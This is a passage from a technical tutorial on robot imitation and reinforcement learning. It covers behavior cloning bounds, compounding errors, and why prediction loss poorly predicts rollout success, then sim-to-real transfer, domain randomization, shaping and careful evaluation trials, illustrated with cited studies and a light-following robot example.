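DAgger's main drawback is how much of the demonstrator's time it takes. At the kart's five steering commands per second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes. The Mario experiment used 5,000 examples in each of 20 rounds, which would take a person more than five hours at the same rate. The planning program supplied them automatically because it had access to the game's internal state. On a real robot, an unreliable policy also has to drive during training. Meanwhile, a person gives steering commands that the robot doesn't carry out, and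 it is hard to steer well without seeing the effect.

### When cloning avoids the penalty

For years, the squared term was a standard argument for collecting corrections. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that plain cloning can avoid the squared term under certain conditions. They studied the *logarithmic loss*, ln(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 90 percent and 4.6 when p is 1 percent.

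The proof considers whole runs instead of single moves. Until the policy first departs from the demonstrator's actions, both pass through the same states. The chance of at least one departure is therefore the same whether the demonstrator or the policy controls the robot. A departure can lose at most R, the value of the whole run, so the policy's shortfall is at most R times the chance of a departure.

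Foster and colleagues then limited that chance. With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, the shortfall is at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose there are a million candidates, success is worth one point, and δ is 5 percent. With 1,400 demonstrations, the policy's success rate is then within 10 percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether a run has 100 steps or 1,000. A longer run requires a lower error per step, but each longer demonstration also contains more examples.

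The guarantee has several conditions:

- The candidates include the demonstrator's own policy.
- The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Otherwise, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of n.
- The variety of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the run, which is reasonable when one network chooses every action.
- The total reward for a run stays within a fixed range. If every step can earn a point, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is still better than its square.

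Under these conditions, for some classes of policies, corrections like DAgger's can't improve on cloning. They can still help when each step has its own separate policy. Foster and colleagues also acknowledged that their comparison may miss practical complications, such as a network that can't represent the demonstrator's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer runs didn't increase the policy's shortfall.

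### Why continuous actions are harder

A robot arm's commands are usually continuous numbers, such as joint angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that this undermines the earlier guarantees. If the demonstrator steers 12.30 degrees and the policy steers 12.31, a count of exact matches treats the move as wrong. In their example, the policy's average prediction error shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, but the policy still almost never matches the demonstrator exactly. The ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound and the chance of a departure in Foster and colleagues' analysis are then both 100 percent.

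Rounding each command to one of a limited set of values makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces small errors that can also grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues then proved that in some problems the error during rollouts is at least 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrations, where T is the number of steps, up to a ceiling and ignoring constant factors. This multiplier is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result holds even when the robot settles down by itself after a disturbance and the demonstrator is smooth and predictable.

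The proof uses two robots that respond differently to commands in situations the demonstrations barely cover. Each has a demonstrator whose policy keeps it steady but would make the other robot unstable. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which robot it has, so a policy that imitates well may amplify small errors on one of them. In a simulation of such a problem, sending random commands or no commands caused larger errors at first, but these errors didn't build up, and both methods ended up doing better than every learned policy.

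The dispute comes mainly from different assumptions about whether the learner can match the demonstrator exactly. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the policy to take the same actions as the demonstrator in most complete runs, which is realistic when the robot chooses from a few moves. Simchowitz and colleagues assume the policy can only come close to the demonstrator's actions. They also assume that the learner doesn't know how the robot responds to commands and that its policy is "simple", meaning it changes smoothly with the current state, uses no memory, and adds the same kind of random noise in every state.

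Their result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't mean that errors grow exponentially on every robot. In Foster and colleagues' experiment, a walking robot with continuous actions did no worse on longer runs. A trainer can check for growth by letting the robot run on its own and comparing its distance from the demonstrated path after 50, 100 and 200 steps.

### Prediction error and success before 2025

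In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained a variety of networks to steer a simulated car, using data from 80 hours of driving by an automated expert with access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with its results in sets of 25 navigation trials among moving traffic. Steering error was only weakly related to the trial results, and networks with the same error could drive very differently.

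One reason is that an average error doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. In the corridor, a policy that alternates between steering one degree left and one degree right stays within a few millimeters of the middle, while one that always steers one degree left drifts toward the wall. Their average errors are the same size. Codevilla and colleagues tried measures that added up errors over several steps or gave them more weight at high speed. The best of these had correlations with driving performance more than 60 percent higher than that of the usual squared error.

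Choosing a policy by prediction loss could work badly for robot arms too. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar and colleagues compared versions of a policy saved at different points in training. On the Square task, the best version succeeded in 80.7 percent of runs, while the one with the lowest loss on held-out data succeeded in 2.7 percent. On another task, Transport, the figures were 64.0 and 0.7 percent. Using more held-out data didn't improve the choice, and success sometimes rose as the loss rose.

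### Evidence from vision-language-action models

Studies of newer models have found that prediction error can be useful for some comparisons and misleading for others. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 27 vision-language-action policies on 49 simulated tasks, ranking them by squared error on held-out demonstrations and by success in rollouts. The rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the policy with the lower error always succeeded more often.

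The agreement between error and success depended on how the policies differed. It was perfect for five versions saved at different points in training. For policies trained on different amounts of data, however, higher error went with higher success, with a correlation of +0.90. Choosing among three model designs by squared error gave a policy whose success rate was 25.8 percentage points below the best. Each comparison involved only three to six policies, so the individual figures are rough.

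An ordinary average gives too much weight to movements that hardly affect success, such as the path an arm takes while it carries a bottle. Huang and colleagues therefore had an AI model mark the critical parts of each demonstration, such as grasping and inserting, and measured the error only there. They also allowed for small differences in timing. With these changes, the correlation over all 27 policies improved to −0.87, and the policy with the lowest error was the most successful in every comparison.

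In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested whether prediction error indicates success on a real, low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy, including the vision-language-action models SmolVLA and π0.5, on 12 to 200 demonstrations, then compared the errors of 82 saved policies on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 rollouts.

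Within each kind of policy, those with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error didn't predict which would do better. Across different kinds of policy, the order was almost reversed, and the one with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. The reversal arose partly because Cowling measured the errors over different numbers of future steps, and distant actions are harder to predict.

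That policy failed mainly because the arm never moved, which happened in 96 percent of its rollouts, rather than because of drift. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the person started moving, and a policy that stays still predicts those moments perfectly. In a rollout, staying still leaves the camera image unchanged, so the policy keeps outputting no movement. Held-out demonstrations can't include this failure, because the person always started eventually.

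When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. The new policies had slightly higher errors on their held-out data, although the two sets of recordings weren't directly comparable.

Failures to start moving also explain most of the difference in success between the two vision-language-action models. After training on 200 demonstrations, the models had almost equal prediction errors, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of rollouts and π0.5 in 73 percent. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71 and 73 percent. Cowling tested one arm on one task, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations, so other robots may have different problems.

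The training loss can be even more misleading than the error of the final actions. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to restore demonstrated actions from versions with added noise, and their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level. During training, their loss on held-out data rose to between two and five times its first measured value, while the error of their final actions fell by up to 29 percent. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended all these runs after a tenth of the planned training.

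### Recovery demonstrations and longer predictions

A trainer can record recoveries without running DAgger. Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the expert's steering in 10 percent of their data so that the recordings showed the expert steering back on course. In the corridor, the person could start some demonstrations 40 cm from the wall and drive back to the middle. The policy should learn only the correction, so the trainer has to leave the disturbance out of the actions the policy copies.

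Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary behavior cloning limits compounding errors if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's policy keeps the robot stable. Collecting such demonstrations takes more time, some of it in awkward or dangerous positions, such as the edge of a staircase, where a person can't safely practice recoveries.

Another remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them out before the policy predicts again. The robot then reacts less often to states produced by its own errors. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, a simple cloned policy had large compounding errors. Diffusion Policy, which can represent more complicated choices, did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection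 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also studies chunking, together with more varied demonstrations, as a way to avoid exponential growth in errors.

Chunking makes the robot slower to react. One of Cowling's policies planned 100 steps at a time, or more than three seconds of movement at 30 steps per second. A light moving at 15 cm/s travels 50 cm in that time. Chunking also relies on the robot staying steady between decisions. For robots that are unstable on their own, such as the bicycle, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from demonstrations can always avoid errors that grow exponentially.

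### Reinforcement learning after cloning

A trainer can also start with cloning and then improve the policy with rewards. A robot that starts with random moves may almost never complete a ten-step task. A cloned policy that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 11 percent of runs (0.8^10), which gives reinforcement learning frequent successes to learn from.

The robot now practices in the states it reaches itself, and the reward can measure the task directly. The robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes and may outperform the demonstrator. If the demonstrator waited on the circle for the light, the robot might discover the faster route to the meeting point. Its prediction error would then rise as its performance improved, so the trainer should no longer use that error to judge the robot.

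This practice has to include new rollouts, because Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound also covers *offline* reinforcement learning, which applies rewards to the existing demonstrations without letting the robot try the task. New rollouts take time, wear out hardware and require someone or something to reset the scene. A faulty reward can also train away good behavior that the robot learned from the demonstrator. To limit this, trainers often add a penalty for departing too far from the cloned policy, but a strong penalty also makes it harder to correct the demonstrator's mistakes.

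### Choosing which saved version to use

Training software usually saves the policy at regular intervals, and each saved version is called a *checkpoint*. Which checkpoints a study compares can change its conclusion. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) compares a policy called ACT with and without an encoder that is used only in training. On a task called Transfer Cube, the average success rate with the encoder was 4.4 points higher at the final checkpoints, but 4.1 points lower at the checkpoints with the lowest loss on held-out data.

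Before comparing checkpoints, the trainer should write down what counts as success and choose a set of starting positions. The tests should use the same software settings the robot will use in its job, including the length of its action chunks. On Transfer Cube, averaging the actions from overlapping chunks raised the success rate of the version without the encoder by 15.6 points, so testing it without averaging would have underestimated how well it performs with averaging.

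The trainer can then use held-out demonstrations to find broken training runs and to see when the action error stops falling. The error should cover the same number of future steps for every checkpoint, and it is useful to report the error on the critical parts separately. For policies that learn by removing noise, the trainer should measure the error in their final actions instead of the training loss. A low error on the training demonstrations does not show that a policy will succeed, because a policy can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly and still fail at the task. In Cowling's study, the policies trained on the fewest demonstrations fit them most closely but had the lowest success rates.

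A trainer can quickly check for starting problems by showing each policy the images from just before the demonstrator first moved and seeing whether its predicted actions would move the robot. Cowling proposed this test but hasn't yet shown that it predicts which policies will start. Failing it is therefore a warning sign, not enough reason on its own to reject a policy.

Next, the trainer picks about six checkpoints for rollouts. They should come from different points in training, including the end, and from repeated training runs if there are any. Repeated runs can differ widely. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their prediction errors differed by only about 1 percent. With DAgger, the checkpoints should come from several rounds, because the last round's policy isn't necessarily the best.

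Each candidate gets ten rollouts from the same starting positions. The trainer should mix the order of the candidates' runs, so that a change in the lighting or a worn gripper doesn't affect only one candidate. For each run, the trainer should record whether the robot started, how far it got and whether it finished. The best two candidates then get 40 more rollouts each, and the trainer keeps the one with the higher success rate in these new runs. If each run takes a minute, including the reset, all 140 take less than two and a half hours.

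After choosing the checkpoint with the highest score, researchers need new rollouts to measure its success rate, because the score that got it chosen is probably too high. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70 percent and each gets ten rollouts, the best score among them will be about 90 percent on average.

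## Matching the training conditions to the conditions of use

Suppose the light circles at 5 cm/s in the training room and at 15 cm/s in the owner's room. The robot again starts at the center of the circle, drives at 10 cm/s and earns a reward for each move that heads toward the light. In the training room, pure pursuit earns every reward and brings the robot to the light in about 12 seconds. A trainer who watches these runs will conclude that good aiming leads to contact, which is true at that speed. In the owner's room, the policy still earns every reward, but the robot ends up trailing about 75 cm behind the light.

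More test runs in the training room wouldn't reveal this problem. The trainer has to compare the two rooms.

### What has to match

A change in the robot's speed matters as much as a change in the light's speed. If carpet slows the robot from 10 to 8 cm/s, it can no longer catch a light that moves directly away from it at 9 cm/s. Delays do more harm when the light moves faster. If 0.4 seconds pass between a sensor reading and the movement that follows, the robot aims 2 cm behind a light moving at 5 cm/s, but 6 cm behind one moving at 15 cm/s.

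Sensors may be noisier in use than in training, for example when sunlight reaches the photo-sensors. The objects may also differ, as when the Khepera's gripping module had to adjust to larger ones.

A robot's starting positions determine which situations it practices. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe a version of the AutonoMouse with two on/off eyes that sensed light within a cone of about 60 degrees. It had to learn what to do when the light was on but out of sight. A robot that always starts with the light in view gets little practice at searching for it.

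The behavior of people and other machines is harder to match in training because they react to the robot. A trainer who carries the light may unknowingly slow down whenever the robot falls behind, whereas the owner's children may speed up.

### Training in the place of use

The most direct solution is to train the robot where it will work. Then nobody has to measure friction or sensor noise, because the real floor and the real sensors affect every practice run.

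The main drawback is the time needed on the robot, about two days even for Urzelai and colleagues' Khepera in its small arena. A larger robot can also damage itself or its surroundings while it learns.

The conditions can still change after training. A room that was dark in December may have sunlight on the floor in June. The policy may also suit only the robot that learned it. Suppose one robot has a weak left motor and learns to compensate by commanding 10.5 cm/s on the left and 10 cm/s on the right. If the trainer copies this policy to a robot with two good motors and wheels 5 cm apart, the second robot will drive in a circle with a radius of about a meter instead of going straight.

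Dorigo included noise and damage in the AutonoMouse's training. A robot that learns with a disabled part can find a way to do the task without it. However, this training doesn't show what will happen if a robot trains with all its parts working and one fails later. To find out, the trainer would have to disable a part after training and test the robot before it can learn again.

### Modeling the conditions closely

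Training in a simulator is faster and doesn't wear out the robot, but the policy then has to work outside the simulator. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey examined how much the noise in a simulator affects this transfer. They measured how the sensors and motors of a real Khepera robot responded and fitted equations to the measurements. Their simulator traced ten rays from each proximity sensor and represented a desk lamp as five points of light.

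A genetic algorithm then developed neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving to the lamp. Each run included about 11 hours of simulated driving, which took a computer of the time about 40 minutes for obstacle avoidance.

The researchers used three levels of noise: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. They ran the algorithm five times for each task at each level, then loaded the 30 resulting controllers onto the real Khepera. They gave each controller one score out of 10 for the quality of its behavior in simulation and another for how closely the real robot's behavior matched it. The table shows the averages.

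| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Measured noise gave the best average on both tasks, but the evidence is modest because each average covers only five controllers, which the researchers scored by eye.

One controller shows why the noise level matters. It developed without noise, and in simulation it drove around the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the route. The controller's network also ignored the sensors on one side, so the robot ran into objects there.

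Another controller came to depend on the doubled noise. It used one light sensor on each side of the robot, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp exactly, both readings were slightly too low to drive the wheels forward. In the simulator, noise pushed the readings up often enough to keep the robot moving. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The simulated behavior earned 7 points for quality, but only 2 for how closely the real robot's behavior matched it.

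A close match between simulated and real behavior doesn't mean that the robot does the task well. One lamp-seeking controller got 10 points for its match and 5 for its quality, so the real robot accurately reproduced a mediocre behavior. A robot can also succeed despite a poor match. Meyer and colleagues describe a Lego robot that had to explore as much of an open area as possible. Its real paths differed significantly from its simulated ones, but its controllers still worked well.

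A simulator may need to match how errors in different sensors are related, as well as the amount of noise. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of sensors gave highly correlated responses, while the standard noise model treated their errors as independent. Suppose a robot averages eight sensors, each with a typical error of 4 units. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about 1.4 units (4/√8). If all eight sensors have the same error, the average's typical error is still 4 units, so a robot that learned with independent noise will rely too heavily on the average. Adding correlated noise to the simulator improved transfer in Meeden's experiments.

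Close modeling also becomes harder as the robot and its surroundings become more complicated. Even with the small Khepera, Jakobi and colleagues had difficulty simulating the interference between the two ways its sensors measured light. They thought more complex robots would still need training in the real world, at least for now.

A simulator has less to model if training uses some of the robot's real parts. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Adrian Thompson in which an evolving circuit drove a robot's real motors while the wheels spun in the air. A computer calculated where the robot would have gone and supplied the sonar echoes it would have received, so the simulator didn't need a model of the circuit or the motors.

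A network's success rate can fall even when it transfers well from simulation to a real robot. In another experiment from the same survey, Yamauchi and Beer trained a network in simulation to tell two landmarks apart by sonar. The network they chose recognized the landmarks correctly in simulation, but in 17 of 20 trials (85 percent) on the real robot. With so few trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be from about 62 to 97 percent.

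### Varying the simulator

A trainer who can't measure the conditions of use exactly can vary them in the simulator instead. In *domain randomization*, each practice run uses conditions chosen at random from a range somewhat wider than the trainer expects in use. The first run might have a light moving at 6 cm/s and a dry floor, and the second a light moving at 14 cm/s and a slippery floor. A policy that depends on one value will fail in many of these runs, so training favors policies that work across the range.

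Jakobi and colleagues' simulator added fresh noise throughout a run. In domain randomization, a condition such as friction usually stays the same for a whole run, so a robot with memory may be able to estimate it from its first few moves and adjust.

The trainer has to decide how wide the range of training conditions should be. A range that is too narrow may leave out the real conditions, while one that is too wide may make the robot cautious and worse at the task in ordinary conditions.

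Suppose the circling light makes one lap and then switches off. The robot can see where the light is and which way it is moving, but not how fast. Its only safe plan is to drive to a point on the circle ahead of the light and wait there. The drive takes 10 seconds, so the point has to be at least as far ahead as the fastest light can travel in that time. This distance along the circle is 150 cm for lights of up to 15 cm/s and 300 cm for lights of up to 30 cm/s. The table shows how long the robot takes to make contact.

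| Light speed | Robot that knows the speed | Robot trained for up to 15 cm/s | Robot trained for up to 30 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm/s | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s |
| 10 cm/s | 10 s | 15 s | 30 s |
| 15 cm/s | 10 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| 30 cm/s | 10 s | no contact | 10 s |

If no light in the owner's room moves faster than 15 cm/s, training for speeds up to 30 cm/s doubles the time to contact in every run without any benefit. With a range of up to 45 cm/s, the robot would take 90 seconds to meet the slowest light, exceeding the owner's 60-second limit. A learner that maximizes its average reward might instead learn a policy that misses the fastest lights, so the trainer should check the results at each speed separately.

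The robot that knows the speed always needs only 10 seconds. Better sensors, or enough memory to estimate the speed from two sightings, can therefore help a robot more than adjusting the range.

The amount of random variation also matters when the variation is in the robot's own actions. Milano and Nolfi added random changes to the actions of simulated walking robots trained with OpenAI-ES. Tiny changes, with a standard deviation of 0.01, improved the results on two of three tasks and made no significant difference on the third. Much larger changes, with a standard deviation that started near 1, worsened the results on all three.

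Strong variation can also rule out behaviors that need precision. In the Atari games Centipede and Breakout, players trained with OpenAI-ES moved to one spot and stayed there. Players trained with PPO couldn't learn this strategy because PPO adds large random changes to the actions during training, so they learned to play from different positions. This made them better at Breakout but worse at Centipede. A trainer who adds variation should therefore check whether it prevents precise behavior that the task needs.

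### Temporary help

If a robot rarely succeeds in its real working conditions, the trainer can make the task easier at first, then remove the help once the robot has learned the easy version. In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) did this by changing the robot itself, and they called the changes "training wheels".

Their robot, a single hopping leg on a boom, weighed 600 grams. A motor swung the hip back and forth in a fixed rhythm, and the learner chose the center and size of the swing. The reward was the robot's average speed, or zero if it risked damage, such as by landing on its ankle. Most combinations of the two settings gave zero reward, so a learner that tried only those had no information about which change would help.

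The researchers first removed the weight that stood in for the batteries and electronics, which reduced the robot to 415 grams, or 69 percent of its normal weight. Later they put back part of that weight, bringing the robot to 84 percent, and finally all of it. To see how much this helped, they mapped the rewards for the whole range of settings at each weight. The lightest robot received some reward in 46 percent of settings, the middle one in 25 percent and the full-weight robot in 20 percent.

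The map also showed why they needed the middle stage. The best setting for the lightest robot was barely inside the region that earned rewards at full weight. If the learner hadn't quite reached this setting when the full weight returned, it could have received no reward to guide it. At the middle weight, the rewarded region extended well around this setting, so the learner could continue from there.

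A typical successful session took around 10 minutes, and the fastest robot reached 0.35 meters per second. When the researchers started the learner at full weight from settings that earned no reward, it changed the settings at random without improving.

Removing help at the wrong time can also be dangerous. At every weight, the best settings were close to a "cliff", beyond which the reward fell suddenly to zero and large swings tended to make the robot crash violently. The direction of the cliff changed with the weight, so a setting that was safe for the light robot could be unsafe for the heavy one. Going back to the lighter robot isn't automatically safe either, so Heim and colleagues suggested saving a good policy from each stage and using it whenever the trainer returns to that stage.

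They had the complete maps and used their judgment to decide when to change the weight. No such map exists for a robot with thousands of settings, but its trainer can try a few small changes to the policy under the next condition before switching to it. If some of the changes get clearly more reward than others, the learner can use those differences to improve.

Extra practice in a rare situation can also help. Meyer and colleagues describe a Khepera robot that Stefano Nolfi trained to clear small objects from an arena. The robot had to avoid other objects while it was carrying one. Nolfi found it useful to make this happen more often than it normally would, because the robot might otherwise have had little practice at it. These conditions were deliberately different from those in use, so the robot's score in them couldn't predict how well it would clear a normal arena.

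### Learning in use

The robot can also continue learning after it starts its job, so that the trainer doesn't have to predict every condition. In one case that Jakobi and colleagues mention, controllers evolved in a simulator worked badly on a real Khepera robot, but worked well after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. Most of the training still took place in the simulator, and the training on the real robot only had to correct the simulator's errors.

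Some controllers adjust themselves every time they start. Meyer and colleagues describe Nolfi and Parisi's robot, which had to find a target in an arena with either dark or white walls. Part of its neural network produced desired values for the motor commands, which were used to train the rest of the network during the run. Over the generations, the robots learned to find the target faster in whichever arena they were in. The designers still had to know in advance that the walls would vary.

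In another experiment from the survey, by Floreano and Mondada, the connections in a robot's network kept changing while it drove. Such networks showed signs of resisting sensor damage better than fixed ones.

A robot that learns from rewards while in use still needs a source of rewards. The owner's room may not have the overhead camera that measured the distance to the light in training. The robot also has to try new actions, and some of them will fail while it is supposed to be working. If a condition doesn't occur for several months, the robot may forget the behavior it learned for that condition. For example, the noise robot could forget how to reach the shelter if the owner's house is always quiet.

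A robot that resumes learning only when its local score drops, as Urzelai and colleagues' modules do, may not adapt at all if the reward is misleading. It should also monitor results that matter to the owner, such as the time since it last touched the light.

### Changing a benchmark on purpose

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare policies. If a benchmark always puts the cup in the same place, a robot can get a high score by learning one movement, even if it can't find a cup elsewhere. A trainer can check for this by changing one condition at a time without retraining the policy.

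Suppose a robot arm puts a cup on a plate in 96 of 100 runs of the original test. It succeeds in 94 runs in dimmer light and 90 when the trainer moves the camera slightly, but only 35 when the trainer moves the cup 10 cm. This suggests that the arm needs more practice with different cup positions, but the trainer should first check that the arm can still reach the cup, for example by having a person operate it.

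For robots that follow written instructions, the trainer should change the instruction as well. Rewording "put the cup on the plate" shows whether the robot depends on particular words. Asking for the bowl instead, with the same objects on the table, shows whether it uses the instruction at all. If it still picks up the cup, it has probably learned to do that whenever it sees that table.

The robot may work in dim light or with a moved camera but fail when both occur, so the trainer should also repeat some runs with several changes at once.

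### A table for the trainer

The table below is an example for the robot that trained with lights moving at up to 15 cm/s and waits for them 150 cm ahead. The trainer should fill in the first three columns before training and the last one after testing. Where the range in use extends beyond the range in training, the trainer has to widen the training range, change the robot or limit where the owner uses it. Problems in different rows can add up. On carpet with a half-second delay, this robot takes 13 seconds to reach the meeting point, so it misses any light faster than about 11.5 cm/s.

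| Condition | Range in training | Range in use | What happens outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 5 to 15 cm/s | 5 to 15 cm/s | Above 15 cm/s, the light passes before the robot arrives |
| Friction | Tile, where the robot drives at 10 cm/s | Tile and carpet, 8 to 10 cm/s | On carpet, the robot misses lights faster than 12 cm/s |
| Delay before moving | None | Up to 0.5 s | The robot misses lights faster than about 14 cm/s |
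| Sensor noise | As measured at night | Day and night | Unknown until the trainer tests the robot in daylight |
| Objects | One lamp | One lamp and a bright window | The robot sometimes drives to the window |
| Starting position | Center of the circle | Up to 50 cm from the center | From the far side, the robot misses lights faster than 10 cm/s |
| People and other machines | None | Two adults and a robot vacuum cleaner | Unknown until the trainer tests the robot with them in the room |

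## Assessing the trained robot

Urzelai and colleagues give two possible reasons why a trained robot might fail its final test. Either the robot hasn't learned what its trainer taught, or it has learned correctly and the trainer taught the wrong thing. The assessor has to find out which, because each fault needs a different repair. More practice can help a robot that turns the wrong way, but not the light follower, which already turns correctly.

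A success rate alone can't distinguish these two faults, so the assessor needs to measure local and global performance separately, preferably on the same runs. The easiest way is to keep the reinforcement program running during the final rollouts and record which moves would have earned a reward, without sending the signal to the learner. For a cloned policy, the demonstrator can label a sample of states from these rollouts, as in DAgger.

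The assessor also has to decide in advance what counts as high performance. The owner's requirement sets the threshold for global performance, and a calculation like the one for the straight chase sets it for local performance.

### Four results and the next experiment

| Local performance | Global performance | Likely explanation | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The training worked in these conditions | Test at the limits of the conditions of use |
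| High | Low | The reward is wrong, the conditions differ from training, or the task is impossible | Repeat the test in the training conditions, then have a person drive the robot |
| Low | High | The local measure is wrong or needlessly strict | Run more rollouts with learning off and look at what the unrewarded moves do |
| Low | Low | The robot hasn't learned what the trainer taught | Repair the learning, then measure both again |

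The light follower can end up in any of these rows. When the light circles at 5 cm/s, pure pursuit works and both scores are high. The assessor can accept the robot for that speed, then raise the speed in small steps. Contact takes longer as the light approaches the robot's own speed of 10 cm/s, and the robot is acceptable only below the speed at which runs start to exceed the owner's 60-second limit.

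At 15 cm/s the local score is still perfect, but the robot never touches the light. If the robot succeeds back in the training room, the conditions have changed. A person then drives the robot by remote control, seeing only its sensor data. A driver who goes to the circle and waits will touch the light, which proves that the task is possible. (If the driver fails, the task may still be possible, so the designers should also do the calculation.) Finally, the assessor scores the driver's run with the reinforcement program. The run earns far fewer points than a minute of useless pursuit, so the reward is faulty, and the trainer should replace it before the robot practices any more.

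A robot that drives straight to the meeting point has a local score of zero and touches the light in 10 seconds. The assessor should keep this policy and question the measure. Sometimes the measure is merely too strict. Suppose the owner's light moves straight away at 2 cm/s and the robot makes 80 percent of its moves correctly. The robot would fail a 90 percent minimum, yet it gains 4 cm/s on the light and closes a gap of 100 cm in about 25 seconds. Before dropping a local measure, the assessor should check whether it serves another purpose the owner values, such as keeping the robot away from walls.

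A robot that drives in random directions heads toward the light on about a quarter of its moves and rarely touches it. If the trained robot does no better, the trainer should look for a fault in the learning, such as rewards not reaching the learner or swapped left and right sensors. Practice with a stationary lamp is a good test because any working learner should manage it. Once the learning is repaired, the robot may score 100 percent and still fail to catch the light at 15 cm/s. The reward was already faulty, but this had no visible effect until the robot learned to follow it.

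The assessor should fill in the table separately for each important condition. A robot that always reaches slow lights and never reaches fast ones might have an overall success rate of 70 percent, which describes neither case.

### Running a sound trial

People can disagree about whether a run succeeded even when they watch it together. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink. It emptied the cup, paused above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the researchers called this a failure and a third called it a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behavior write a detailed definition of success before testing and that someone else apply it, since a second person is more likely to notice gaps.

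For the light, a run could count as a success if the robot's bumper touches the lamp within 60 seconds and nobody touches the robot. The assessor should also decide beforehand which runs to discard, such as those in which the lamp goes out. Otherwise the assessor may be tempted to discard a run because it went badly.

The starting positions used in testing should match those the robot will encounter in use. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, with five runs of each policy per arrangement. The policies succeeded in 72 and 80 percent of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. An evaluator who happened to test one policy from the easy arrangements and the other from the hard ones would have found a large difference between two similar policies.

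To compare policies, an evaluator should run each of them from the same starting positions. To estimate how often one policy will succeed in use, it is better to draw many different starting positions at random, because fifty runs from five positions provide much less information about the rest of the room than about those five.

Repeating known positions also helps detect changes in the surroundings. After somebody rearranged their laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran one of the shirt policies again from four of the old positions. The policy had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from these positions, but it failed in all eight new runs. If nothing relevant had changed, a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 500 times.

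The robot should not change during the test, so the assessor should switch learning off. In Urzelai and colleagues' experiment with larger objects, learning came on whenever the gripping module fell below 100 percent correct responses, so the module was learning almost all the time. The system also didn't save what a module learned during a run in the genetic string that described the controller. Reloading that string restored the module to its state before learning, so two people could test the "same" controller and see different behavior. If the robot will keep learning in its job, the assessor should save its settings before and after every run and report early and late runs separately.

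Evaluators shouldn't know which policy they are watching. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute had the evaluator run every policy once from each starting arrangement in its real trials, in random order and without knowing which was which. The evaluator put the objects back in place by matching the live camera view to a transparent image of the intended scene. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that the people who recorded the demonstrations shouldn't be the evaluators, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well.

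For each run, the evaluator should record how far the robot got and how it failed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a list of yes-or-no questions for this. One of their pancake policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs, but the answers showed that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It usually failed to pick the pancake up afterward, so the trainer should work on that step.

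Two other policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, and in six of its seven failures it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The other succeeded in 14 of 20 runs and always picked the bar up, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An owner might prefer one kind of failure to the other.

Evaluators make mistakes with such lists too. The Toyota team had other people check about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 real rollouts. These reviewers disagreed with the original evaluators about success in 2.3 percent of the cases and about the individual questions in 6.25 percent. An error rate of 2 percent is harmless when two policies differ by 30 points, but it matters a great deal when the owner requires 99 percent success.

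### What a success rate from a few trials means

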